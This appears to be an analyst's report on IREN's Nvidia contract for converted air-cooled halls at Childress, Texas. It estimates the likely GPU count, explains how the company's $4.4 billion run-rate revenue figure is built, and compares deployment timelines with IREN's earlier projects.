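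The remaining danger for IREN is that Nvidia is its supplier, its customer and a possible future investor, so trouble at Nvidia could affect all three roles at once. On 20 November, IREN's shares fell 13.4% from their opening price in a selloff across AI infrastructure companies, and 24/7 Wall St. showed Nvidia down 8.8% the same day. One day's trading is little evidence of whether Nvidia would honor a five-year contract, and Nvidia has far more money than most of IREN's possible customers. But a slump deep enough to make Nvidia want to cut its rent would also make it hard for IREN to find a replacement customer.

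## What the hardware and the halls imply

The price of the Dell order, the available power and the hardware specifications point to roughly 25,000 GPUs in the Nvidia cluster. This estimate could be off by several thousand in either direction.

### Air-cooled servers and liquid-cooled racks

An air-cooled Blackwell server holds eight GPUs, two conventional processors and fans. It comes in two main versions, the B200 and the newer B300, which has more memory and draws somewhat more power. The GB300 NVL72, which IREN is installing for Microsoft, uses the same generation of GPU as the B300 but puts 72 in a single rack.

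| | Air-cooled B200 or B300 | GB300 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs sharing the fastest links | 8 (one server) | 72 (one rack) |
| Typical heat per rack | 30–60 kW, with two to four servers | 130–140 kW |
| Main way of removing heat | Fans | Coolant piped to the chips |
| Racks needed for 25,000 GPUs | About 800–1,600 | About 350 |

Heat limits how densely GPUs can be packed. If air warms by 15°C as it passes through the machines, removing 60 kW takes about 3.3 cubic meters of air per second. A 135 kW rack would need about 7.5 cubic meters per second, which is very hard to force through a single cabinet. Water that warms by 10°C can remove the same 135 kW with a flow of about three liters per second. Air-cooled GPUs therefore have to be spread over more floor space, which old mining halls have plenty of.

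The two designs also differ in how many GPUs each GPU can exchange data with at high speed. Inside an air-cooled server or an NVL72 rack, each GPU can send about 7.2 terabits per second to the others over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection. Data leaving an air-cooled server travels over an ordinary data center network at about 0.8 terabits per second for each B300, or 0.4 for each B200. A GPU in an air-cooled cluster can therefore reach seven others at NVLink speed, compared with 71 in an NVL72 rack.

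This matters most for models too large to run well on eight GPUs and for training runs in which thousands of GPUs constantly exchange results, where the NVL72 has a clear advantage. Air-cooled servers can also train large models, though engineers must work harder to limit traffic between servers, and they lose little on work that fits inside one server. A B300 server has about 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to run a trillion-parameter model at reduced precision. It is well suited to fine-tuning, smaller training runs and most research experiments. Nvidia's "internal workloads" could include many of these, but neither company has described them in enough detail to tell.

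### What a mining hall lacks

A bitcoin mine and an air-cooled GPU hall both have to bring in a lot of electricity and blow out a lot of heat. At the temperature rise used above, fans have to move around 3,000 cubic meters of air per second to cool 55 MW of computers. A mine of that size already has openings and fans on roughly this scale, along with transformers and heavy cabling. Liquid cooling would require pipes, pumps and heat exchangers that a mine doesn't have.

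Even where a mining hall's incoming power supply is ample, electricians have to rebuild much of the distribution between the transformers and the racks before the hall can run GPU servers. Mining computers usually sit on simple shelves with one power feed each. GPU servers are heavy, go into racks and have several power supplies, which ideally draw on separate feeds so that one fault does not stop the machine.

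Backup power is probably the largest gap, since bitcoin mines can generally do without it. How much Childress needs depends on the customer. A training job can restart from its last saved state after a failure, so Nvidia might accept batteries that give the machines time to shut down safely. A service answering users' requests around the clock would need generators as well.

Cooling is harder in West Texas than in British Columbia. Summer afternoons at Childress can pass 38°C, while most air-cooled servers are rated for intake air of no more than about 35°C. Miners can slow down or switch off on such days. A GPU hall has to filter out dust and cool the incoming air by evaporating water or running chillers. Both cooling methods take power that would otherwise be available for computers.

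IREN has to build the network almost from scratch. Mining machines exchange very little data, whereas every GPU in the new cluster needs its own high-speed port, and the switches that join the servers need many more links to each other. A cluster of 25,000 GPUs would need tens of thousands of optical cables. The two fiber routes into the campus help move data in and out, but not between the GPUs. IREN also has to control access to the halls more strictly, since the machines are worth far more than mining computers and will hold a customer's research.

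IREN has not published a budget for refitting the 60 MW. Its early plan for Horizon 1, at $300–350 million for 75 MW, gives a rough idea of what reusing a building might save. At that rate, 60 MW of new liquid-cooled space would cost $240–280 million, or 15–18% of the Dell order. The actual saving is smaller because refitting also costs money, and a hall stops earning mining revenue before its GPUs start earning any. IREN gave this gap as one reason its revenue fell in the quarter to March 2026.

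In its May results, IREN also listed the risk that it might fail to design and deploy liquid cooling successfully. In August, it expanded that warning to cover "liquid and air cooling systems". Lawyers expand such lists for many reasons, so the change doesn't indicate a particular problem at Childress, but it is consistent with IREN having come to depend more on converted halls.

### Estimating the number of GPUs

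To estimate how many GPUs the site can support, divide its power by its PUE to get the power that reaches the computers, then divide that by the power each GPU needs. In 2025, IREN assumed 1.93 kW for each B200, including its share of the server, network and other equipment. IREN (2025) used a PUE of 1.1 to estimate how many Blackwell GPUs its British Columbia sites could hold. With those figures, 60 MW supports about 28,300 GPUs (60,000 kW ÷ 1.1 ÷ 1.93 kW). Dell's $1.6 billion price, which includes servers, storage and networking, then comes to about $57,000 per GPU.

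An air-cooled B300 chip draws up to about 1.1 kW, compared with 1.0 kW for the B200. Scaling IREN's per-GPU figure by the same ratio gives about 2.1 kW. The table shows the result under different assumptions.

| Model | Meaning of 60 MW | PUE | Estimated GPUs | Dell price per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Gross | 1.1 | 28,300 | $57,000 |
| B200 | IT | Not needed | 31,100 | $51,000 |
| B300 | Gross | 1.1 | 26,000 | $62,000 |
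| B300 | Gross | 1.2 | 23,800 | $67,000 |
| B300 | IT | Not needed | 28,600 | $56,000 |

The 60 MW is almost certainly gross capacity. IREN announced it in the same release as a plan to reach 480 MW in 2026, which counts Horizon 1 to 4 at their gross capacity of 300 MW. The campus total also supports this, because Horizon 1 to 4 and the 300 MW of air-cooled halls in IREN's plans would leave 150 MW of the 750 MW at Childress, exactly enough for Horizon 5 and 6 if they are the same size as the first four. IREN switched to IT megawatts in its August targets, so later figures are not directly comparable.

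The GPU model is less certain. In May, IREN described the equipment only as air-cooled Blackwell, and it did not name a model in its August results. 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026), a Chinese report on its November results, does not name one either. The B300 is the better guess, because IREN (2026) had ordered more than 50,000 of them in March for air-cooled halls at Childress and at Mackenzie, British Columbia. But the B200 is much faster at the high-precision arithmetic that some scientific simulations require, and Nvidia may want the cluster for such research.

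A PUE of 1.1 is probably too low for Childress, since IREN used that figure for sites in a much cooler climate. IREN also has to provide enough power for the hottest day rather than the average one. The row with a PUE of 1.2 is therefore at least as plausible as the one above it.

IREN's published GPU counts also imply fewer GPUs per megawatt than the formula. For British Columbia, it claimed room for more than 60,000 Blackwell GPUs in 160 MW, although its own assumptions would give about 75,000. Scaled down to 60 MW, the published figure comes to 22,500. The May 2026 plan has a total of 480 MW, and subtracting the 300 MW for Horizon 1 to 4 leaves 180 MW for about 74,000 GPUs in air-cooled halls and a small liquid-cooled one, or about 24,700 per 60 MW. This may be the best single comparison because most of the 74,000 are B300s, and it includes whatever margin IREN's engineers now allow.

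### Checking the estimate against earlier prices

Three earlier purchases provide a check that does not depend on power.

In September 2025, IREN bought 12,400 GPUs for about $674 million, including processors, storage, network fees and onsite services. That is about $54,000 each, and at that price $1.6 billion would buy about 29,400. But only 57% of the GPUs in the September order were B300s. Another third were B200s, and the rest were from AMD. The price is also too low for the Childress purchase because 29,400 B300s would need about 68 MW at a PUE of 1.1, more than the halls can supply.

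The March 2026 order is closer to the Dell order in time, cooling and location. IREN expected it to add about $3.5 billion of spending in the second half of the year for more than 50,000 B300s, or just under $70,000 each. At $70,000 each, the Dell order would buy about 22,900 GPUs. The March figure includes labor, some of which Dell's price may not cover, so the comparable unit price could be a little lower and the count a little higher. But if IREN had to pay part of the March bill outside those six months, the true unit price was higher.

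According to AllMind AI's transcript, IREN was aiming in November 2025 to have 140,000 GPUs by the end of 2026, including 23,000 for existing deployments and 40,000 for an expansion in British Columbia. That leaves about 77,000 for its $5.8 billion Microsoft order, or about $75,000 per GPU. An NVL72 rack contains more networking and cooling hardware per GPU than air-cooled servers do, so $75,000 should be near the top of the range for the Nvidia cluster unless prices rose sharply in the following six months. At that price, $1.6 billion would buy about 21,000 GPUs.

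The price and power estimates overlap between about 23,000 and 28,000 GPUs, and the March price and the May density both suggest the lower half of that range. An estimate of 25,000 implies about $64,000 per GPU and around 3,100 servers. If the GPUs are B300s, they would draw about 58 MW at a PUE of 1.1, or 63 MW at 1.2, so a hot site might support slightly fewer. The count also determines the effective hourly price Nvidia is paying per GPU.

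### How far the conversion has got

The 50 MW of air-cooled halls that IREN was already refitting at Childress in May are separate from the Nvidia contract. But they are the closest thing to a trial run for Nvidia's 60 MW, because they are the same kind of hall, in the same climate, and probably use the same hardware.

In March, IREN expected to install the new B300s at Mackenzie and Childress in phases through the second half of 2026. In its August results release, the company reported progress on the Horizon buildings and on a loan for the Mackenzie GPUs, but gave no separate update on the air-cooled halls at Childress.

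In its report on the November results, 金融界 said IREN's operating IT capacity rose from 41 MW to 93 MW over the quarter to September. Horizon 1 accounts for 50 MW of the 52 MW increase. Unless IREN retired other AI capacity that quarter, very little converted air-cooled capacity can have entered service at any of its sites, and most or all of the first 50 MW at Childress was still not in service at the end of September.

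In November, IREN was building 0.8 GW across several campuses, including Childress, and the first 0.3 GW was in the final stage of construction. That matches its 2026 target, so it probably includes the initial 50 MW. IREN has not said how much of the work on Nvidia's 60 MW is complete. It has moved its target for having all its 2026 capacity in operation from December to January 2027, and warned that this could slip to the end of February. It blamed changes in customers' requirements and the timing of suppliers' deliveries. IREN may therefore finish the initial 50 MW at about the time it wants to start serving Nvidia, and both projects need the same specialists for testing.

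### What the arithmetic can bound

Power sets the firmest limit on the number of GPUs. Even if all 60 MW reached the computers, the halls could run only about 31,000 B200s at IREN's assumed draw, so a claim of 40,000 GPUs would have to be wrong or involve more space. The lower limit is less certain because it depends on prices. If IREN ordered unusually large amounts of storage or longer warranties, it could have received only 20,000 GPUs for its $1.6 billion.

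Airflow or floor space in the Childress halls could also keep the cluster smaller than 60 MW would allow. IREN plans to add liquid-cooled systems at three British Columbia sites in 2027 to use "power headroom" there, which suggests that its air-cooled GPUs at those sites will not use all the available electricity.

These calculations can't show whether the halls will be ready when Dell ships, or whether thousands of servers will work together well enough for Nvidia to accept them. A network fault can delay a cluster even if it has enough power and cooling. If IREN's operating IT capacity rose by about 50 MW and no new Horizon building explained the increase, that would be good evidence that converted halls had entered service. Investors would also need IREN to report capacity or revenue by customer to tell whether those halls were serving Nvidia.

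## How the $4.4 billion run-rate figure is built

The Dell systems should add about $0.7 billion a year through the Nvidia contract, less than a sixth of the $4.4 billion in annualized run-rate revenue (ARR) that IREN announced with the order. The other $3.7 billion comes from Microsoft and from GPUs for other customers, many of whom IREN had yet to find in May. The company's release of 26 May, titled "IREN Targets $4.4bn in ARR with Blackwell Deployment at Childress", could be misread as attributing the full amount to the Dell systems.

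### The parts of the total

IREN listed the components in a footnote to that release. The table's last column shows how much of each it had already sold, according to the notes to its 7 May results. Amounts are in billions of dollars a year.

| Component | ARR | Basis | Under contract in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1.9 | Average annual revenue over the contract | 1.9 |
| Nvidia | 0.7 | Average annual revenue over the contract | 0.7 |
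| Other GPUs in British Columbia and at Childress | 1.8 | IREN's estimate for about 74,000 GPUs | 0.5 |
| Total | 4.4 | | 3.1 |

The first two rows divide each contract's value by its five-year term. Microsoft's $9.7 billion comes to $1.94 billion a year, and Nvidia's $3.4 billion comes to $0.68 billion. Adding the $1.8 billion brings the total to $4.42 billion. IREN's earlier target of $3.7 billion is the same sum without the Nvidia contract, which the company had announced nearly three weeks before.

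IREN estimated the $1.8 billion portion of the total from its own assumptions about which GPUs it would install, how much customers would use them and what they would pay. Only $0.5 billion of it was under contract, all at Prince George in British Columbia. The remaining $1.3 billion, or about 30% of the $4.4 billion, had no customer, which is why IREN described the total as "not fully contracted".

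IREN's $3.7 billion ARR target for the end of 2026 excludes Nvidia. Without Nvidia, its contracted ARR is $2.4 billion, or 65% of the target. The share looks like 84% in the 7 May release because IREN put the target on the same line as its full $3.1 billion of contracted ARR, which includes Nvidia.

### Two ways to calculate a run rate

IREN (2026) calculates ARR as the hourly price times 8,760 hours, plus storage and other charges. When it raised its target on 20 July, it specified that this formula counts only commissioned GPUs. The Nvidia contract therefore adds nothing to ARR until IREN commissions the contract's first machines. The contribution then grows with each batch and reaches the full amount on the day the last batch enters service, even though IREN may have earned very little from the contract by then.

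In May, IREN calculated the Microsoft and Nvidia run rates from each contract's average annual revenue instead of using the formula. The two methods agree only if the customer pays the same amount every month of the term. Suppose Nvidia's five years include a six-month build-up in which it pays, on average, for half the machines. IREN would then collect $3.4 billion over the equivalent of 4.75 full years, and the run rate at full service would be $0.72 billion instead of $0.68 billion. A price that fell in later years would also push the early run rate above the average. Either way, IREN's rounded $0.7 billion is a reasonable figure for the first year of full service.

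### The price per GPU-hour

Running the formula backwards gives the price Nvidia is paying. A cluster of 25,000 GPUs, the best estimate from the power supply and Dell's price, provides 219 million GPU-hours a year (25,000 × 8,760). Dividing $680 million by that gives $3.11 per GPU-hour, though the result depends heavily on the number of GPUs.

| GPUs | Basis for the count | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
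| 20,000 | Unusually large spending on storage or warranties | $3.88 |
| 23,000 | Bottom of the likely range | $3.38 |
| 25,000 | Best estimate | $3.11 |
| 28,300 | IREN's 2025 assumptions about power per GPU | $2.74 |
| 31,000 | All 60 MW reaching the computers | $2.50 |

Around the middle of the table, adding or removing 1,000 GPUs changes the hourly price per GPU by about 12 cents. Because this is a managed service, these prices also cover storage, software and engineers. If those made up a tenth of the price, Nvidia would pay about $2.79 an hour for each GPU alone in a cluster of 25,000.

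IREN's other figures allow two rough comparisons. Its estimate of $1.8 billion a year for 74,000 GPUs works out to $2.78 per GPU-hour. Microsoft's $1.94 billion a year works out to $2.88, assuming the roughly 77,000 GPUs implied by IREN's 2025 plans. At $2.78, Nvidia's $680 million a year would cover about 27,900 GPUs, close to the top of the likely range.

That is only weak evidence for a larger cluster. The 74,000 GPUs include some older and cheaper models, and IREN's unknown allowance for idle time lowers their average. Nvidia also signed six months after Microsoft, in a rising market. A price a little above $3 is therefore believable for a managed cluster of 25,000 GPUs.

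In July, IREN raised its year-end target from $3.7 billion to more than $4 billion, which gives some idea of how fast prices were rising, since both figures are based on the same 480 MW. Microsoft's contract was already fixed, so the whole increase had to come from the other GPUs, whose share rose from $1.8 billion to at least $2.06 billion. If there were still 74,000 of them, their average price rose to about $3.18 an hour. IREN therefore expected roughly as much from its other customers by July as it was probably getting from Nvidia, and it has since signed contracts at even higher prices.

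### Targets, contracts, operations and revenue

IREN reports four revenue figures that are easy to confuse, partly because it calls three of them ARR. Target ARR is the rate it hopes to reach by a given date. Contracted ARR covers GPUs that have a customer, including those that have not yet arrived. Operating ARR covers only those in service. Recognized revenue is what IREN has earned over a past period under accounting rules, and is the only one of the four in its financial statements.

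The table sets out the figures by date and shows whether each includes the Nvidia contract.

| Date in 2026 | Quantity | Amount | Nvidia contract included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Contracted ARR | $3.1 billion | Yes |
| 7 May | Target ARR for the end of 2026 | $3.7 billion | No |
| 26 May | Target ARR once the Nvidia cluster is running | $4.4 billion | Yes |
| 30 June | Operating ARR | $0.5 billion | No |
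| 20 July | Target ARR for the end of 2026 | More than $4 billion | No |
| 20 July | Contracted share of that target | About 85%, or $3.4 billion | Almost certainly not |
| 26 August | Operating ARR | $1 billion | No |
| 27 August | Contracted ARR for 2026 capacity | $4 billion | Almost certainly not |
| Quarter to 30 September | Recognized AI cloud revenue | $200 million | No |
| 5 November | Operating ARR | $1 billion | No |
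| 5 November | Target ARR for 31 January 2027 | More than $4 billion | No |

The $3.7 billion year-end target excludes the Nvidia contract. It is based on the 480 MW that IREN planned to have by the end of 2026, while the 60 MW for Nvidia is part of its 2027 expansion. IREN also said in May that the Nvidia contract would raise ARR from $3.7 billion to $4.4 billion, which makes sense only if the $3.7 billion did not already include it.

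It is less clear whether the $3.4 billion of contracted ARR in July included Nvidia, because IREN named Nvidia among its customers in the same release. IREN also announced new contracts that day worth $2.8 billion in total. If the $3.4 billion included Nvidia, contracted ARR had grown by only $0.3 billion since May, and the new contracts would have to last more than nine years on average. If it excluded Nvidia, the growth was $1 billion and the average length about 2.8 years. IREN put the average across all its contracts at about four years, a figure raised by Microsoft's five-year term, so it is only plausible that the $3.4 billion excluded Nvidia.

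The August figure of $4 billion appears to exclude Nvidia too. IREN described it as contracted ARR "for 2026 capacity", and Nvidia's service is due to start in 2027. If the figure included Nvidia, contracted ARR from other customers would have fallen slightly since July, even though IREN had signed several more.

In May, the main weakness in the $4.4 billion figure was the $1.3 billion that IREN had not yet sold. Its contracts then grew from $2.4 billion to $4 billion in under four months. By late August, IREN had found customers for nearly all of the unsold portion, at better prices than it had assumed. The May footnote therefore matters less now, and the main uncertainty is whether IREN can deliver the machines.

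### Whether $4.4 billion still stands

IREN has not restated the $4.4 billion since it raised the smaller target. The highlights of its August results include no new combined figure. Press coverage of its November results gives only the target of more than $4 billion, which EconoTimes' *IREN Targets More Than $4 Billion in ARR by Jan. 31, 2027* (2026) still used on 4 December.

Adding Nvidia's $0.68 billion to the current target gives about $4.7 billion. This is the closest current equivalent of the May figure, but IREN has not adopted it as a target. The $4.4 billion figure combines the Nvidia contract with an earlier forecast for the other sites, and IREN has since replaced that forecast.

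To get from $1 billion of operating ARR to $4 billion, IREN needs about $1.5 billion from the other three Microsoft buildings, at roughly $0.49 billion each, and about another $1.5 billion from its remaining GPUs. The Nvidia cluster would add $0.7 billion to that. If the Microsoft buildings are late, IREN would reach the headline total later, but the Nvidia revenue need not be affected unless the two projects compete for the same staff or parts.

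### How run rate compares with revenue

IREN's operating ARR of $1 billion is equivalent to $250 million a quarter. The company recognized $200 million of AI cloud revenue in the quarter to September, 20% less than that. The gap was wider in the quarter to June, when it recognized $70.5 million and the ARR at the end of June was equivalent to $125 million a quarter.

Rapid growth can explain the gap between ARR and revenue in both quarters. ARR is measured at the end of the quarter, while revenue also reflects the earlier weeks, when fewer machines were working. 金融界 divides the September quarter's $200 million into $135 million of cloud services and $65 million of leasing. The leasing revenue probably came from Microsoft's first building, which would earn about $121 million in a full quarter. At that rate, $65 million is about seven weeks' income, which fits a handover in mid-August.

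The services revenue offers a modest test of how well ARR forecasts revenue. At the end of June, IREN's GPUs had an ARR of $0.5 billion, or $125 million a quarter. Over the next three months, IREN earned $135 million from services and added almost no capacity apart from the Microsoft building. Some of that revenue may have come from Mirantis, which joined the group in August. Even so, ARR appears to have been a fair guide to the next quarter's revenue from machines that were already running, though it is a much poorer guide for machines that have yet to arrive.

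Under a hypothetical schedule, IREN puts a quarter of the cluster for its Nvidia contract into service at the end of each month from February to May 2027. The contract would then contribute its full $680 million to ARR by June, but IREN would have recognized only about $142 million in revenue from it in the fiscal year ending that month.

Downtime can reduce revenue even after the ramp-up. The formula uses all 8,760 hours in a year, but machines fail and need maintenance. Customers who reserve a whole cluster normally pay whether or not they use it, so light use by Nvidia would not necessarily reduce IREN's revenue. An outage might reduce it if the contract gives Nvidia a credit for lost hours. Each 1% of hours credited would cost IREN about $6.8 million a year.

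### How much would be left after costs

ARR measures sales before expenses. The table is a rough estimate of a full year of the Nvidia contract, in millions of dollars. It applies the 86% gross margin of IREN's whole AI cloud business in the September quarter, spreads the $1.6 billion price of the Dell systems evenly over five years, and assumes that IREN borrows the full price at a hypothetical 6% and repays a fifth each year.

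| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue from Nvidia | 680 |
| Direct running costs, at 14% of revenue | −95 |
| Depreciation of the Dell equipment | −320 |
| Interest, averaged over five years | −58 |
| Remainder | 207 |

About 30 cents of each dollar of run rate is left, from which IREN still has to pay for its head office, tax and refitting the halls. A managed service probably needs more staff than the average IREN contract, which would lower the margin. At 9% interest, the remainder would fall by about another $29 million. But if the GPUs were still worth something after five years, the annual cost of the equipment would be lower.

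The 86% margin can mislead because it can't include depreciation of the hardware. Dell's equipment alone costs 47% of what Nvidia will pay over the contract, and the proportion for Microsoft is higher. EconoTimes reported the margin alongside a net loss of $263 million for the quarter, which was more than IREN's revenue of $228 million. A company can double its operating ARR in three months and still lose money heavily, particularly while it is hiring, borrowing and retiring mining machines ahead of new income.

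### What the backlog adds

IREN's backlog of unearned contract revenue is another way to check whether the Nvidia contract has started. Unlike ARR, the backlog covers all remaining years of a contract and shrinks as IREN provides the service. According to 金融界, the November total of just over $20 billion consisted of $9.6 billion from Microsoft, $3.4 billion from Nvidia and $7.2 billion from AI developers, research labs and resellers.

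Nvidia's share was still the full value of its contract, which indicates that IREN had recognized no revenue from it by the end of September. Microsoft's share had fallen from $9.7 billion to $9.6 billion, roughly consistent with $65 million of revenue. Because the figures are rounded to the nearest $0.1 billion, IREN could have served Nvidia for a month or so without a visible change in the backlog. Operating ARR makes that very unlikely, because the $0.5 billion already running in June and the $0.49 billion from Microsoft's first building account for the whole $1 billion, leaving not enough for even a quarter of the Nvidia cluster.

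The backlog doesn't show whether Nvidia has paid anything in advance. Under accounting rules, a prepayment is a liability until IREN provides the service, so IREN could have received several hundred million dollars from Nvidia and the backlog would still be $3.4 billion.

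## How long earlier deployments took

IREN's first large order of air-cooled GPUs took about nine to eleven months to enter service. If the Nvidia cluster takes as long from the signing of the Dell agreement on 19 May 2026, it will enter service between mid-February and mid-April 2027. That fits the early-2027 target but leaves little time for a delay like the one now affecting IREN's Microsoft buildings.

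IREN uses the term "time-to-compute" for the time between a decision to build or order and the point when GPUs start doing paid work. It calls this "the defining constraint in AI", a claim that favors IREN because its main asset is sites that already have power.

### The steps from order to revenue

The table shows how far the halls for Nvidia had got by early December 2026, on the public evidence.

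| Step | What has to happen | Halls for the Nvidia cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power | A grid connection and substation | Done; the campus has drawn power since 2023 |
| Hall | A building with suitable cooling and electrical distribution | Building exists; IREN reported in August that conversion was progressing |
| Delivery | Dell ships the systems to Childress | No shipment announced |
| Installation | Technicians rack the servers and connect power | No start announced |
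| Network | Technicians link the servers to each other and to storage | No start announced |
| Testing | Engineers find faults and run the whole cluster under load | No start announced |
| Acceptance | Nvidia confirms that the service meets the contract | IREN expects revenue to build up during 2027 |

The first step, securing power, is usually the longest. Daniel Roberts told investors on 5 November that a company starting to look for large amounts of power now would easily be waiting into the 2030s, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026), a Chinese account of the call. IREN has therefore avoided years of waiting at Childress. The later steps take months, and IREN has run late on them in 2026.

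Some steps can overlap. In August, electricians were still refitting the first air-cooled halls at Childress while other crews installed GPUs there, according to the call transcript *IREN Limited*.

By 5 November, Horizon 2, the second Microsoft building, was complete, with the racks powered, the GPUs in place and the fiber laid. Dell was still commissioning the systems, and IREN did not expect to hand them over until January at the earliest. Part of that wait was for network changes that Microsoft requested, so a project without such changes might finish sooner. At the Nvidia halls, a similar wait would come after IREN had paid Dell.

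### Horizon 1 and the 14-month claim

*Full Year 2025 IREN Ltd Earnings Call* lists the start of construction at Horizon 1 among the company's achievements for the year to June 2025. Microsoft signed a contract that November, and IREN upgraded the design. According to AllMind AI, the buildings would now meet a standard equivalent to Tier 3, which lets technicians maintain equipment without shutting down the data center.

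The handover in August 2026 came more than seven months after IREN's original deadline, the end of 2025. The customer and the specification had changed, so only part of that gap can count as delay. The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026) reported that Nvidia had also given the building Exemplar Cloud status, which it awards to cloud providers after testing their clusters.

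Roberts said in November that the project took about 14 months from groundworks to a certified cluster of GB300s. He compared this with an industry benchmark of 18 months just to build a 50 MW data center, a figure he attributed to the property firm JLL.

The 14-month figure is only just consistent with the public dates. Fourteen months before mid-August 2026 is mid-June 2025, and construction had begun by the end of that month. If groundworks started in April, the true figure would be about 16 months.

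The comparison is unfair to IREN in one respect, because IREN's figure includes installing and testing the GPUs and JLL's does not. Horizon 1 holds roughly 19,000 GPUs if IREN divided its Microsoft order equally among the four buildings.

But unlike many builders, IREN already owned the land, had a live grid connection and substations, and had staff on the campus. It also counts from groundworks, after the early design work. If JLL's 18 months include design, permits or a utility connection, the two figures measure different things. And IREN is comparing its only finished Horizon building with an industry average.

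The result also depends on when the count ends. Microsoft asked for network changes after it had accepted the building, and counting until IREN completed them would bring the total to 19 or 20 months. That would instead be unfair to IREN, since JLL's benchmark doesn't cover a customer's later requests. Horizon 1 was a fast project by any reasonable reading, but its four-month lead depends too much on how the months are counted to use as a forecast.

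It is also unclear whether IREN is getting faster. In August, Roberts called Horizon 1 a template, with the same design, suppliers and site team used for all four buildings. A handover at the end of January 2027 would come almost 15 months after November 2025, when IREN was already speeding up construction of all four. But crews have had to build the other three at the same time, and Microsoft's changes account for some of the wait.

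Most of Horizon 1's 14 months went on work that the air-cooled halls don't need, including groundworks and a new shell. Only the last few steps apply to both.

### Microsoft's changes and the slipped target

After the August handover, Microsoft asked IREN to reconfigure and upgrade part of the network so that the full 200 MW could serve the newest frontier models. IREN gave this request as the main reason for moving its target of more than $4 billion in ARR from year-end to 31 January 2027, or possibly the end of February. The changes probably affect all four buildings, since 200 MW is their combined total, although *IREN Says New AI Cloud Customers Are Prepaying 90% of the Chips* (Ehsan, 2026) places the rework at "the 200 MW Horizon 1 site".

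Roberts said the extra capital cost was negligible, covering new cables, labor and a different installation method. IREN will owe no penalties for the change, according to 金融界. Horizon 1 also appears to be earning money during the rework. IREN still counted it in November's $1 billion of operating ARR, and expected to recognize about a quarter of that as revenue in the three months to December.

*AI丨因雲商Iren計劃延期 微軟據報削減數據中心支出*, a report in Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞, summarizes an article in The Information that linked delays at Childress to a shortfall in Microsoft's spending. Microsoft spent about $5 billion less than expected in the September quarter because data center capacity it planned to lease was late. Microsoft did not name the companies responsible, but people familiar with the matter told The Information that IREN was one of them. They did not say how much of the $5 billion was due to IREN.

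ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026) describes the $5 billion as a cut to Microsoft's full-year forecast. It also reports that Business Insider used satellite images of building sites to investigate the delays.

The two accounts are not quite consistent. In August, IREN was promising Horizon 2 to 4 for the December quarter, so a delay into January cannot explain spending that was missing in September. Microsoft may have been working to an earlier schedule, or most of the shortfall may have come from other suppliers.

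Microsoft's request may not be the only reason for Horizon 4's new date, because the project would probably have missed its year-end target anyway. On 5 November, its GPUs were still weeks from arriving. IREN would have had to install, connect and test a building full of them by 31 December, while Dell was still commissioning Horizon 2.

The main lesson for the Nvidia contract is that a customer's needs can change after the hardware is installed. Nvidia's certification did not prevent this at Horizon 1, because a cluster can perform well on Nvidia's tests and still have the wrong network for Microsoft's models. Nvidia is the customer at the air-cooled halls, so its technical standards and acceptance tests should match more closely. It could still change its requirements, and if it did so before acceptance, IREN's revenue would be delayed.

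### The air-cooled conversions

Prince George, British Columbia, is the best precedent for the Nvidia halls because IREN has finished an air-cooled conversion there. The table compares it with the other conversions.

| Site | Earlier plan | Outcome or latest report |
|---|---|---|
| Prince George | More than $500 million in ARR by the end of March 2026 | About $500 million at the end of June; air-cooled GPUs fully commissioned by late August |
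| Mackenzie | GPUs in phases through the second half of 2026 | GPUs in racks in the first two buildings by late August; remainder then due by December |
| Canal Flats | Conversion to start "soon", as of November 2025 | IREN switched the plan to liquid cooling, with installation in 2027 |
| Childress, first 50 MW | GPUs in phases through the second half of 2026 | Refitting and installation under way in August; most or all not in service at the end of September |

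When IREN ordered 12,400 GPUs in September 2025, it set a March 2026 target for Prince George. Its AI cloud revenue for the June quarter was too low for it to have met that date. It reached the target roughly three months late, nine months after the order, and had commissioned the whole air-cooled fleet within eleven months of the order.

Mackenzie is following a similar timeline. IREN ordered the site's GPUs in March 2026 and had filled racks in two buildings by late August. But hardly any of those machines can have been in service by the end of September, because IREN's operating capacity barely grew outside Horizon 1. If Mackenzie meets the new January target, the deployment will have taken ten or eleven months from the order.

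Applying those intervals to the Dell agreement gives the range from mid-February to mid-April. The later end is more likely because the Nvidia cluster is about twice the size of the September 2025 order and Childress is hotter than Prince George. But IREN's crews have done this work before, and the first 50 MW at Childress should expose problems specific to the site.

Canal Flats suggests a different risk, that of waiting too long to fill air-cooled halls. These halls offer a quick way to add capacity in 2026 and 2027, but fewer customers may want air-cooled GPUs later. IREN's chief commercial officer, Kent Draper, said in August that demand had driven the move to liquid cooling and that most customers would want liquid-cooled GPUs over time.

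### What delays AI capacity elsewhere

Other companies have also found that power can decide whether a project goes ahead. In October 2026, Microsoft, a major customer of Nscale, another neocloud, withdrew from a data center that Nscale was planning in Essex, England. Patrizio (2026), in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*, attributes the decision to the wait for a grid connection. Dina (2026), in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*, notes that Nscale was then preparing to raise $3 billion on the stock market. Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, considers how the withdrawal could damage that plan.

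Texas also has a long queue for grid connections. By the end of 2025, developers had asked ERCOT to connect more than 200 GW of large new loads, over twice the highest demand its grid had ever met. Many of those projects will never be built, but genuine ones have to wait alongside them, which supports IREN's view that a connected site is valuable.

When the AI boom began, the shortage of chips was better known than the shortage of powered buildings to run them in. By late 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was saying the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked powered buildings. GPUs have not become plentiful since. Roberts said in November that Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, would be extremely scarce in 2027. The Dell order is for Blackwell, so it avoids the competition for the newest chips.

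Memory supply is a more immediate risk to that order. IREN's finance chief, Anthony Lewis, said in November that supply was tight across the industry, especially for memory and solid-state drives, and that GPU prices would keep rising. Dell cannot ship a server until it has every part, so a shortage of drives can hold up GPUs that Nvidia delivered on time. Lewis added that higher hardware prices quickly raise the hourly prices of new contracts, but that does not help with the Nvidia contract, whose value IREN had already agreed.

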